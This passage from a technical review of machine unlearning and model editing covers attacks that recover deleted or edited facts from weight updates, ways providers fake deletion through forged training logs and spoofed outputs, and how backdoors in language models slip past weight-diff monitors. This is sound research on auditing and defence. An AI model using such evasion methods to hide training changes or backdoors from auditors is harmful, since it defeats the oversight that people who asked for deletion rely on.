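The models had also memorised their training data unusually well. The researchers had trained them for five passes on a few thousand short texts. In a test on a smaller model with 1.1 billion weights, the share of texts recovered exactly rose from 51% after four passes to 76% after five and 84% after six. A sentence that appeared only once in the trillions of words used to train a commercial model would presumably be much harder to recover.

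With four passes of training, the attack recovered 5% of the deleted texts after exact retraining and 51% after approximate unlearning. This appears to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results for Phi-1.5 on the invented authors. They extracted 12% of the texts after exact unlearning but 7% to 9% after approximate unlearning, which was hardly better than the 7% they got from the old model alone.

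The two attacks depend on different signals. Wu and colleagues' attack needs sensible predictions from the new model, and most of the approximate methods damaged the model so badly that its predictions were of little help. The attack in *TRACE* uses the changed rows of the token table, and it benefits when unlearning makes the new model assign the deleted text a very low probability. Retraining from the public model on thousands of remaining texts also changes the rows for their vocabulary, so the list of changed rows no longer singles out the deleted text. An attacker who already knows how a text begins doesn't need that list, so exact retraining offers less protection against them.

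### Other people's records

A deletion can also expose people who didn't ask for one. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, having both models made it slightly easier to tell whether a remaining record was in the training data, but the AUC stayed below 0.6. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its attack, which uses both models, was up to 12% more accurate for remaining records than an attack that uses only one.

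The risk is much greater if the attacker can request deletions. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks that are secure as long as nobody deletes anything. Once the system honours deletion requests by perfect retraining, an attacker who contributed only a few records can request their deletion and reconstruct almost the entire data set from the results. This is a theoretical result about specially chosen tasks, so it doesn't establish that an ordinary language model would fail this way. But it does show that perfect retraining isn't always safe for the people whose data remains.

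### When the comparison reveals little

Deleting many records at once can hide each of them among the others. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, the attack's AUC for logistic regression fell from 0.97 with one deletion to 0.84 with ten deletions out of 5,000 records. *TRACE* recovered about 95% of the deleted news and author texts from Llama 2 with eight deletions, but only 71% to 74% with 128, although a wider and slower search can make up for some of this loss. By contrast, the size of the forget set made little difference in Wu and colleagues' attack, because their attacker already knows how each text begins and can extract the texts one at a time.

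Good generalisation protects some models but not others. The attack's AUC was about 0.51 against neural networks that had barely overfitted, but 0.88 against a decision tree that had overfitted just as little. The important factor is how much one record changes the finished model, and the gap between training and test accuracy measures this only indirectly.

Adding unrelated training data in the same round of retraining does little to hide which data changed. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues doubled the amount of public text while adding a planted phrase, and the phrase's score stayed at 3.04. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, and their attack's success rate fell only slightly. Each attack relies on changes in the probability of particular phrases, and text about other subjects has little effect on those probabilities.

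Training the model again afterwards works better. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained on the planted phrase and then on another batch of public text, and released only the final model, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. In *TRACE*, further training on retained texts after unlearning also weakened the attack, though the attack still did better than a search based on the old model's perplexity alone. In the first experiment, the later training reduced the new model's memorization of the phrase, so neither version had memorized it well. After a deletion, the old model still has the text memorized, and further training of the new model cannot change that.

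## Can an auditor detect an edit or prove a deletion from the weights?

An auditor can often detect an edit from the weights and can sometimes work out what it changed. But weights alone cannot prove that a developer deleted a record, because training on different data can produce almost the same weights. Proof of deletion has to include evidence of how the developer produced the model.

### Naming the new answer from one snapshot

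KSTER needs the weights from before and after an edit, but an auditor who downloads a published model often has only the later version. Youssef and colleagues studied this situation for ROME and a revised version of it. Their auditor has the edited weights and knows which matrix the editor changed, but doesn't know the subject, the question or the old answer.

As in a template attack, the auditor first practises on examples with known answers. The researchers made many single-fact edits, each starting from the original model, and saved the edited matrices. They then placed 600 of these matrices in the model, one at a time, and trained the other weights in the same layer until the model produced the answer each edit had inserted. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the model could get the answer only from the edited matrix.

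They tested this on new edits in four language models. They named the inserted answer in 88.5% to 99.7% of cases when the edits concerned the same kinds of fact as the practice examples, such as where an organisation has its headquarters, and in 85.5% to 99.7% of cases for 11 kinds of fact not among the practice examples. They attribute this accuracy mainly to the new answer's prominence after an edit.

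The auditor learns the new answer that the edit wrote into the model, but not the person or thing it concerns. If the edit planted a falsehood, the answer can be a useful clue. One test edit changed the model's answer about where the Greek army has its headquarters to Glasgow, and an auditor who found "Glasgow" could start asking the model about places. But after a privacy edit, the new answer may be a placeholder unrelated to the person.

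### Undoing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also tried to restore the original answers without the original weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition sorts by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values. An edit that makes one answer unusually prominent should add a large component. In the earlier example, the edit changed the identity matrix into [[2, 2], [0, 1]], and the singular values went from 1 and 1 to about 2.9 and 0.7. Youssef and colleagues therefore removed the largest components.

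The table gives their results for ROME. The last two columns are based on 310 edits and use the number of removed components, up to 15, that worked best for each model. An output counts as restored if its next token matches the original model's.

| Model | New answer named, familiar kinds of fact | New answer named, other kinds | Original output restored | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
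| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method works best when the edit dominates the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest component of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, and the researchers had to remove several components to undo most edits. Removing the new answer was also easier than restoring the old one. In GPT-J, for instance, about one output in five was neither the inserted answer nor the original.

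An auditor without the old model can't tell whether reversing an edit restored the original answer or produced a different one. Llama 3 originally continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", but after the edit was reversed, it wrote "for the New York Jets". A test that compares only the first token would count this as a success, because both continuations begin with the same token.

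### Has anybody edited this model?

Both experiments began with models that the researchers knew they had edited. To find out whether they could also detect an edit from the weights, they removed different numbers of components from edited and unedited matrices and had the models continue 100 passages from Wikipedia. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. This difference could be the basis for a test, but the averages don't give the rate of false alarms, and an auditor would have to judge a single model of unknown history.

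Checking a particular fact is easier. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations and output probabilities to decide whether an answer came from the original training or a later edit. It needed few training examples and still worked when they came from a different model and data set. But the auditor has to know which facts to check, and the paper's 2024 version leaves detecting whether a model has been edited at all to future work. *The Tokens Remember* also found that a released model can be enough to show that somebody changed a given fact, and often to recover the earlier answer.

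Unlearning can leave evidence in a single snapshot too, at least when a developer removes a whole category. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* examined small image classifiers from which the researchers had removed one or three of ten classes. For each class, they searched for the input that the model would assign to that class most confidently. They found high-confidence inputs for the remaining classes, though the images looked like noise to a person. For removed classes, the model's confidence was noticeably lower.

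The test identified the missing class even after full retraining, because the retrained model still has an output for that class but was not trained on any examples of it. The same would be true of a model whose original data never included the class, so the test can show that a model lacks the class but not that the class was deleted.

A second group of attacks in the paper compares the classifier's weights with those of small models the attacker trains. These attacks approached 100% success in most tests on street numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs and did less well on handwritten digits and clothing. The paper treats 50% as random guessing, but it defines success as the share of classes the attacker correctly labels as removed or retained. With one class removed out of ten, an attacker who labelled every class as retained would score 90%.

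### Comparing a model with its base

Many published models are adapted from another public model, called the base model. An auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the adapted model's and examine everything that the later training changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used this difference to monitor models without any of the later training data.

They applied singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix that writes to the model's main stream of activations and kept the 20 largest directions from each. They then ran ordinary queries through the model and recorded how closely its activations lined up with each direction. The monitor flagged any later query that produced a value outside the recorded range.

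Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, or harmful content in general. The monitor flagged between 36.21% and 95.42% of the queries on these topics. The researchers could sometimes recover the supposedly removed knowledge by adjusting the activations along the same directions.

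False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more ordinary queries. After n − 1 of them, the next ordinary query falls outside the range for a given direction only if its value is the highest or lowest of all n, which has a probability of about 2/n. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 1,280, so the monitor would have to process 256,000 queries before this upper limit fell to 1%. In tests on models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on), the measured false-alarm rate was already below 1%.

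Detection is much less reliable without the base model for comparison. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to the final weights alone, detection ranged from perfect in some models to nearly random in others.

A flag on a removed topic is evidence about what changed. It can also be evidence against a claim of exact unlearning, because a model trained to suppress Harry Potter might treat questions about him in a special way. There would be no reason to expect this from a model that had never trained on the subject.

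### False alarms and blind spots

Two papers from November 2026 measured how often auditors misread the difference between a model and its base. Both concern backdoors, which add a behaviour, so their success rates don't carry over directly to deletions. But an auditor looking for a deletion would also have trouble telling a suspicious change from the ordinary effects of training.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) reduced each weight difference to a page listing the words that the change affected most. A language model read the page and a short description of the update's intended purpose. The backdoor made a small programming model send web requests to the wrong address. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). At these rates, if one update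 in a hundred had such a backdoor, fewer than a third of the flags would be correct.

The reader found none of the 48 backdoors that Bulut had trained into adapters, which are small matrices added to a model instead of changing all its weights. It also missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. Running the model was at least as effective as reading its weights. Given a comparison of the old and new models' outputs on six example tasks, the reader found 46 of the 47 original backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

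The purpose of a change is often impossible to judge without its description. When Bulut's description identified the new address as intentional, the reader correctly flagged only one of the 47 updates. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a company changed its model's answers about Alice would need to know what Alice had asked for.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. The best method translated the main directions of the weight difference into words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words it produced included one that revealed the backdoor. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it in a list of mostly irrelevant words.

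They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the secret phrase, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be side effects of training. In one, a method ranked the secret phrase highly, but it did the same for the control, which had been trained on the phrase without learning to misbehave. In an unlearning audit, the corresponding control would be a model trained further on the same subject with nothing deleted.

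Every method failed under some condition. Methods based on outputs or activations failed when the training had penalised any change in behaviour on ordinary text. The weight-based methods still worked then, but they failed when the researchers reordered the model's internal units. Reordering doesn't affect what a model does, since the connections move with the units, but it changes the position of almost every number in the affected matrices. Subtracting the base weights then gives a large difference that has little to do with the training.

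### Marks that users plant in advance

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually has to check whether it complied without access to the weights. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that users set up before they hand over their data. Each participating user adds a private mark, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some of their images and gives all the marked images the same wrong label. A model trained on these images learns to give that label to images with the mark. After asking for deletion, the user submits marked images and counts how often the model still gives them the wrong label.

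Sommer and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the company deleted the data and that it did not. The user can wrongly accuse an honest company or wrongly clear a dishonest one. Suppose a model trained without the user's data gives the chosen label to 10% of marked images by chance, and a model trained with the data gives it to 80%. The user submits 30 marked images and accuses the company if at least 11 get the label. An honest company would be accused about once in 11,000 tests, and a dishonest one would be cleared less than once in ten million.

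In the experiments, 5% of users took part and marked half of their data. With 30 queries, both error rates were below one in a thousand. When the company used a standard defence against backdoors, the marks became less effective but the test still worked.

The test works only for people who marked their data before training, and only if the company doesn't know which user is asking. It also covers only the model that answers the queries, so the company could have kept the data elsewhere or used it in another model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites later work by Zhang and colleagues, according to which a dishonest company may be able to game such schemes.

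### When the provider controls the answers

An auditor who relies on a model's outputs has to trust the company that supplies them. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built image classifiers that gave the outputs expected after unlearning while their internal representations stayed the same. To fake the removal of a whole class, they changed only the final step that turns those representations into an answer. To fake the removal of individual images, they left the model unchanged and replaced its answers. Existing output-based tests wrongly confirmed the unlearning in about 97% of cases.

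Their alternative compares the internal activations of the old and new models. Ordinary retraining also shifts activations, so the auditor measures the shift for the deleted images and for a matched set of retained ones. If the shift is clearly larger for the deleted images, the change probably targeted them. The test uses four measures, including which units are active and which other images the model represents similarly, and at least two must agree. To set the threshold, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "deleted" and "retained" and records how large a difference arises by chance.

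This test was right in 98.9% of cases for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of the false claims. The auditor needs to run both models on a system that reports their activations faithfully. If the company could falsify those reports, the auditor still couldn't verify the deletion.

Even a correct result shows only that the model's treatment of the deleted images changed. Zhou and colleagues' examples of unlearning included approximate methods such as SCRUB, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the remaining data. In tests by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, methods of this type left strong evidence of the deleted data. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that a company had run an unlearning method even though the method had not worked.

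### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even with complete and honest access to the weights, an auditor cannot prove that the model could not have trained on a deleted record. Suppose two customers supplied identical records and one asks for deletion. Training with either record gives the same weights, so the weights cannot show whose record the company used.

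This can happen even when the records differ. Developers usually train on small batches of data, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient. If two records would push a weight by 1 and 3, their average is 2. Two other records that would push it by 1.5 and 2.5 have the same average and lead to the same step.

The larger the batches, the easier it is to find a substitute. Let σ² be the total variance of the gradients of single records and b the number of records in a batch. The probability that a batch's average gradient differs from the overall mean by ε or more is at most

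σ² / (b ε²)

When the batch size b is large enough, nearly all batches drawn from the same population have almost the same average gradient, so a batch that contains Alice's record can give nearly the same step as one that doesn't.

Thudi and colleagues call replacing one batch with another "forging". Forging also undermines a more demanding kind of evidence, a training log that lists the intermediate weights and the batch used at each step. An auditor can check such a log by recomputing some of the steps. But a company that trained on Alice's record has a genuine log of that training. To claim that it retrained without her record, the company would only have to replace the batches that contain it. The weights in the log, including the final ones, would stay the same.

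To test this, the researchers trained a small network to read handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, they found substitute batches whose training steps ended about 10⁻⁶ from the recorded weights. They conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". A company can credibly claim only that it used a particular procedure, and an outsider must be able to check that it did.

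Part of this argument depends on the definition of exact unlearning, which compares distributions over models. Two different distributions can produce the same model, just as a fair coin and a biased one can both land heads. The definition is still consistent if a model could have arisen without Alice's record, but that one model can't show which distribution it came from. Thudi and colleagues add that a company free to choose how it samples its batches could make even the distributions match. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a comparison with retraining as "generally not auditable", and proposes instead a criterion of statistical independence, which an auditor can test on a model's outputs.

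### How good are the forgeries?

The practical threat depends on whether an auditor would notice the small errors in a forged log. Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor should accept no error, since a computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result. They proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this too strict for most audits. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions slightly affects the total, and graphics processors often change that order to save time. They therefore measured the errors an honest auditor gets when recomputing an honest log. At standard precision on the original type of processor, the errors were at most about 10⁻⁶, and about 10⁻⁸ for the digit network.

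Forgeries usually produced much larger errors. When every record in a batch had to be replaced, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the honest ones at standard precision. When only one record had to be replaced, some errors were within a factor of ten of the honest ones and others were nearly 100,000 times as large. The close forgeries occurred when the model already predicted the record well, because such a record has a small gradient and hardly affects the average. Training normally uses each record many times, including early on, when gradients tend to be large, and a forger would have to find a good substitute every time.

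Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed auditor can detect the existing attacks, but they also show that it is difficult to choose an error threshold. An auditor who repeats the digit network's training on one type of processor might allow errors of up to 10⁻⁸. If an honest company had used another type, its log could be off by 10⁻⁶ and would fail. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ would let the honest log pass, but that is also roughly the error that Thudi and colleagues reported for their best forgeries.

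Perfect forgeries may exist but be hard to find. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches can produce exactly the same gradient if their entries can be any numbers. But brightness values in real images must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the researchers suspect that finding such a batch with only these values is computationally infeasible, even for very simple models.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about chance. It proves that the share of possible data points that could serve as forgeries with error ε is bounded by

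ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model and the data. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, this is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An honest company would practically never come across such a point by accident. This helps an auditor who finds one, since it suggests deliberate deception, but it doesn't stop a company from constructing one.

These replies weaken the forging attack, but the weights alone still don't prove a deletion. An auditor rejects a forged log by checking steps of the training, which provides evidence about the procedure rather than the weights. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) also describes ways for a provider to pass such checks while keeping the information it claims to have removed. One of them takes as much computation as honest retraining, so the provider would gain little from it except continued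 use of the data. The logs also require a lot of storage. For a model with eight billion weights at two bytes each, one set of intermediate weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and training involves many thousands of steps.

### Checking the procedure

An auditor can test an unlearning method by running it many times on data they control. Sarmasarkar and colleagues choose candidate batches and, in each run, add a random half of them to the training data. They train a model, delete those batches with the method under test, and try to guess from the resulting model which batches it was trained on. If the unlearning is perfect, they guess right about half the time. A higher success rate gives a lower bound on ε, the tolerance in the definition of approximate unlearning.

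They applied this to image classifiers and to models of Shakespeare's text. Unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee gave very small lower limits on ε, consistent with those guarantees. For methods without one, including further training on the remaining data and gradient ascent on the forget set, the limit often exceeded 50 or 60. At ε = 50, a result could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely from one model as from the other, so a guarantee that weak would be worthless.

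The audit can refute a claim but can't confirm one, because a small lower limit may mean either that the unlearning worked or that the auditor guessed badly. It also evaluates a method rather than a particular company's use of it, so it can't show whether a company that adopted a sound method ever ran it on Alice's record.

An auditor could check the individual run with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a company show it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data involved. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds protections against two known kinds of forging, in which a company picks its batches selectively or replaces a deleted record with the most similar one of the same class. The auditor would then not have to infer the company's actions from the finished weights. But the proof would apply only to the model the company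 submitted, and the company could still keep a copy of the old one.

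## Which methods of side-channel analysis carry over to weight updates?

Testing guesses against a predicted signal and recovering a secret in parts carry over best. Practising on similar targets carries over in part, since it can take a great deal of computation with models. Averaging carries over poorly because an observer usually has only one update. A recovered fact is also often much harder to confirm than a recovered key. Cryptographers have a standard test for whether a device leaks at all. Researchers have built similar tests for unlearning but have not agreed on a standard.

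The table compares differential power analysis of AES with KSTER, the attack in which Sun and colleagues identify edited facts from two sets of weights.

| Step | Power analysis of AES | KSTER | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | A 16-byte key | The subjects and questions that a developer edited | In part: a key byte has 256 possible values, but no list covers every possible subject |
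| Signal | Power draw during thousands of encryptions | The difference between two sets of weights | In part: both depend on the secret, but the difference is one exact record |
| Leakage model | The chip draws different amounts of power for a 0 and a 1 | The editing formula leaves the subjects' key vectors in the rows of the update | In part: the formula is exact but applies only to certain editing methods |
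| Guess | A value for one key byte | A subject, then a question | Yes, if the candidate pool contains the answer |
| Statistical test | The gap between two averages | How well a subject's key vector fits the update | In part: scoring carries over, but averaging does not |
| Confirmation | Encrypting a known message | Asking the old model the question | Mostly not: the old model's answer may be wrong or unrelated to the edit |

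### Testing guesses and solving in parts

In both attacks, the attacker makes a guess and predicts what would follow from it. For AES, they use a guessed key byte and a known message to predict one bit. For KSTER, they put each candidate name into a generic sentence, run the old model on it, and record the activation at the name's last token in the shallowest edited layer. This gives the key vector that the editor would have used if the guess were right. The attacker then measures how well this vector fits the update.

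A high score is less conclusive for a name than for a key byte. One of the 256 byte values must be right, but the pool of candidate names may omit the edited subject, in which case the best-scoring name is only the closest match. A closely related name may also score well because a language model tends to represent similar subjects in similar ways, whereas AES scrambles its inputs, so a key guess that is off by one does no better than other wrong guesses.

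The two attacks are most alike in that both solve the problem in parts. If a developer edits facts about 100 of 2,000 possible subjects, there are roughly 10¹⁷¹ possible sets of subjects. KSTER tests each name separately, so it needs only 2,000 tests to choose the 100 most likely. The attacker can reuse the same weight difference for every name, just as a power-analysis attacker can reuse the same traces for every key byte. KSTER then ranks 1,000 question templates for each selected name, which takes another 100,000 tests.

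However, the second stage of KSTER depends on the first, whereas a mistake in one AES key byte doesn't affect the search for the others. If the attacker picks the wrong subject, KSTER still produces a ranked list of questions about it. In a timing attack, by contrast, the attacker can detect a mistake because all later guesses fail.

### Practising on known examples

In a template attack, the attacker first studies a similar device whose key they can set. Some detectors of model edits work in much the same way. DEED, the classifier from *Has this Fact been Edited?*, learns from facts that the researchers have labelled as edited or unedited. *The Tokens Remember* notes that DEED needs the original model to produce these examples. Producing them takes fairly little compute because a ROME edit requires no retraining.

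Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, use almost the same statistics as a template attack to test unlearning methods. Their test, U-LiRA, starts with many practice models, which researchers call shadow models. For a given record, some of these models trained on it and then unlearned it, while others never trained on it. The auditor finds the probability p that each model assigns to the record's correct answer and rescales it as

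o = log(p / (1 − p))

They then fit a bell curve to the values of o in each group. For the model under test, the probability that it trained on the record and then unlearned it is

f_unlearned(o) / (f_unlearned(o) + f_never(o))

where f is the height of each curve at the model's own value of o.

Suppose the values average 4 for models that unlearned an image and 2 for models that never trained on it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the tested model's value is 3.5, the heights of the two curves at that point are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.32, so the probability that the model unlearned the image is 0.73. The auditor would conclude that the model had trained on the image. If unlearning worked perfectly, the curves would coincide and the probability would always be one half.

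A template attacker can record a thousand practice runs on a smart card in minutes, but U-LiRA needs a separate model for each practice run. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and applied each unlearning method to 40 forget sets per classifier, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. The auditor also has to know the training and unlearning algorithms and have similar data. *The Tokens Remember* describes this as unlikely for an outsider who has only a released model.

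### Why averaging carries over poorly

Averaging helps a power attacker because the noise changes from one encryption to the next while the secret stays the same. Kocher (2005) warns in *Design and Validation Strategies for Obtaining Assurance in Countermeasures to Power Analysis* that a leak of a thousandth of a bit per transaction, or less, can be enough to expose a key. At a thousandth of a bit per transaction, an attacker would need at least 128,000 transactions to learn a 128-bit key. A device that encrypts 20 messages a second performs that many in under two hours.

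A saved weight update has no measurement noise to average away, so subtracting the same two files again gives the same numbers. An attacker may still name the wrong subject, and repeating the calculation won't help, if two subjects have similar key vectors, the developer made other changes at the same time, or the right name isn't in the pool.

Chance affects training and unlearning, but an observer rarely gets enough models to average it out. Hayes and colleagues produced 100 models that had trained on a particular image and then unlearned it, varying only the order of the training data. U-LiRA wrongly concluded that ten of them had never trained on the image. A developer normally releases one such model, and an auditor can't tell whether it is one of the misleading ones. The auditor can average over practice models to estimate the two curves more accurately, but still has only one value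 from the model under test.

### Checking the answer

One known message is enough to check a recovered AES key, because a wrong key would almost never pass. Kocher lists this kind of clear result among the advantages of testing devices by attacking them, since the tester either breaks the device or doesn't.

KSTER ends with an answer from the old model, such as a phone number for Alice. The attacker can't tell from this whether the number is really hers, or whether the developer edited that fact. The old model may have been wrong, which could be why the developer edited it. The attacker can check a public fact elsewhere, such as the location of a landmark, but may have no other source for a private one. Researchers can calculate success rates for these attacks because they made the edits themselves. An auditor is in a better position, since the developer or the person who asked for a deletion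 can say what should have changed.

### Testing for leaks without extracting a key

Trying every known attack on every device would take a testing laboratory a great deal of time and expertise, and the list of attacks keeps growing. Leakage assessment instead tests only whether the data a device processes detectably affects its power draw, so a device can fail even if nobody has extracted a key.

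Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, describe the most widely used version, which they first presented at a NIST workshop in 2011. It is usually called TVLA, for Test Vector Leakage Assessment. In its main test, known as fixed-versus-random, the device encrypts one fixed message many times and a series of varying messages many times, always with the same key. The tester mixes the two kinds of encryption so that a gradual change in temperature, for example, affects both equally. For each moment in the traces, the tester then computes Welch's t-statistic:

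t = (X_A − X_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

Here X_A and X_B are the average readings for the two groups, S_A and S_B are their standard deviations, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of traces. The result is the gap between the averages, measured in standard errors. For the smart card in the AES example, sorting the traces by one predicted bit gave a gap of about 15 standard errors.

The device fails if t goes above 4.5 or below −4.5 at the same moment, and in the same direction, in two independent sets of traces. At any one moment, a device that leaks nothing has less than one chance in 100,000 of crossing this threshold. But a trace can contain 100,000 moments, so with only one set of traces the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one half. Requiring the second set lowers that chance to about two in a million, if the moments are independent.

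In up to 896 further tests, the tester sorts the traces for varying messages by single bits or bytes of the cipher's intermediate values. The tester chooses which round of the cipher to examine without telling the manufacturer.

Goodwill and colleagues tried their method on three devices running AES. An unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of data collection, with a t-value of 74.9 in the fixed-versus-random test. An unprotected programmable chip failed within 50 minutes. A similar chip that mixed random numbers into its calculations passed after three hours and 216,000 traces, with no t-value above 3.94. However, they could run only the tests on intermediate values on this chip, because the way it operated did not let them repeat an encryption with the same message and key.

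### What a passed test leaves open

Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, praises the t-test as fast, simple and independent of any particular attack, but notes that it does not measure how hard an attack would be. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, describes a protected design that appears very safe in the test but is easy to break. Because the test compares averages, it can miss a leak that changes only the spread or shape of the readings.

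A weak leak can also escape detection if the tester collects too few traces. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, examined the 2016 international standard that adopted the test. On three ordinary devices, the smallest leaks that let them recover key bytes were gaps of about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. A single test needs about 32,500 traces to detect a gap of 0.04 reliably, but the standard's lower security level required only 10,000. A gap of 0.001 would take almost 52 million traces. Leaks this small can matter, because researchers have broken some protected chips using as many as 500 million traces.

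The standard also made false alarms far more likely. It allowed a 5% chance of error at each moment, whereas the original threshold of 4.5 allows about 0.001%. Whitnall and Oswald calculated that a device with no leak would fail more than half the time if its traces had 600 moments, even with the repeated test. They recommend a stricter threshold, more traces, and a statement of the smallest leak the test could have found. They also warn against measuring security by the number of traces needed for detection, because an attacker who looks for one particular leak may need fewer.

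ISO/IEC (2024), the second edition of the standard, updated the test methods and added a statement that they provide low to medium assurance and do not cover every attack. However, the tests are repeatable and moderately priced.

### U-LiRA and RULI as unlearning audits

Leakage assessment needs a different comparison when the signal is a weight update. An auditor with both snapshots can see that the weights changed, so it is more useful to test whether the new model differs from one that never trained on the deleted data. U-LiRA does this with retrained models as the reference group. Like the t-test, it can reveal a problem without reconstructing the secret.

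Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with an earlier kind of test that applies the same rule to every record. Such a rule works badly because a model can easily predict some records even without training on them. On image classifiers, the best earlier test was right less than 55% of the time for two of the strongest unlearning methods, SCRUB and a method that pushes many weights towards zero. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the best earlier test.

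They also trained Google's PaLM 2 language model on a small data set that included random strings, invented private information and false statements, then tried to remove each group from the model. When they tried this by training further on the remaining data, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at around 80% or higher for the private information and the false statements. For the random strings, accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning and then rose again. By then, the model assigned the strings such low probabilities that they could be distinguished from strings it had never trained on.

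U-LiRA has a weakness similar to the t-test's, because it assumes that each group of values follows a bell curve. In an artificial example where the unlearned group had two peaks, U-LiRA was about 58% accurate, compared with nearly 80% for a version without this assumption.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an audit called RULI, which fits flexible curves instead and tests privacy and efficacy separately. The privacy test measures whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell that it was once trained on a record. The efficacy test measures whether the model's output for a deleted record differs from that of a retrained model.

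RULI's privacy and efficacy tests need different reference models because unlearning some records also changes a model's answers about others. A model that has unlearned other data may treat a record it never trained on differently than a freshly retrained model would. The privacy test therefore uses reference models that never trained on the record but have unlearned other data, while the efficacy test uses retrained models.

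RULI also focuses on the records that the original model memorised most strongly, and mixes them with weakly memorised ones in the forget set. The table shows how this choice affects privacy tests on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each cell gives the test's overall accuracy (50% by guessing), then the share of unlearned images it identified at a 1% false-positive rate (1% by guessing).

| Audit | Images tested | SCRUB | Method that pushes weights towards zero |
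|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random images from one class | 53.8% / 1.1% | 50.2% / 0.5% |
| U-LiRA | Strongly memorised images | 62.8% / 8.6% | 55.7% / 1.6% |
| RULI | Random images from one class | 53.3% / 1.7% | 51.7% / 1.4% |
| RULI | Strongly memorised images | 65.5% / 11.8% | 54.4% / 1.4% |

For SCRUB, the choice of images mattered much more than the choice of audit. For the other method, U-LiRA was slightly more accurate than RULI on the strongly memorised images. For this comparison, Naderloui and colleagues wrote their own version of U-LiRA from its published description.

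RULI's clearer contribution is to test privacy and efficacy separately. In the efficacy test, it distinguished unlearned from retrained models with 67.4% accuracy for SCRUB and 81.1% for the other method. The lower accuracy means that SCRUB came closer to retraining, even though it did worse on privacy. An auditor who measured only privacy or only efficacy could therefore rank the two methods incorrectly on the other measure.

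Accuracy in such a test also limits what a developer can claim under the formal definition of approximate unlearning. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), if a method satisfies the definition with tolerances ε and δ, no test can be right more often than

½ e^ε + δ

If δ is zero, an accuracy of 81.1% rules out any ε below about 0.48. A low accuracy rules out much less, because a better test might still find a difference.

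According to Naderloui and colleagues, auditing 1,200 records with RULI takes 36 times as much compute as training a single practice model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. Both audits can be run without the model from before the deletion, but because they need practice models, in most cases only the developer, or an auditor with the developer's help, could run them.

### What an accepted standard would add

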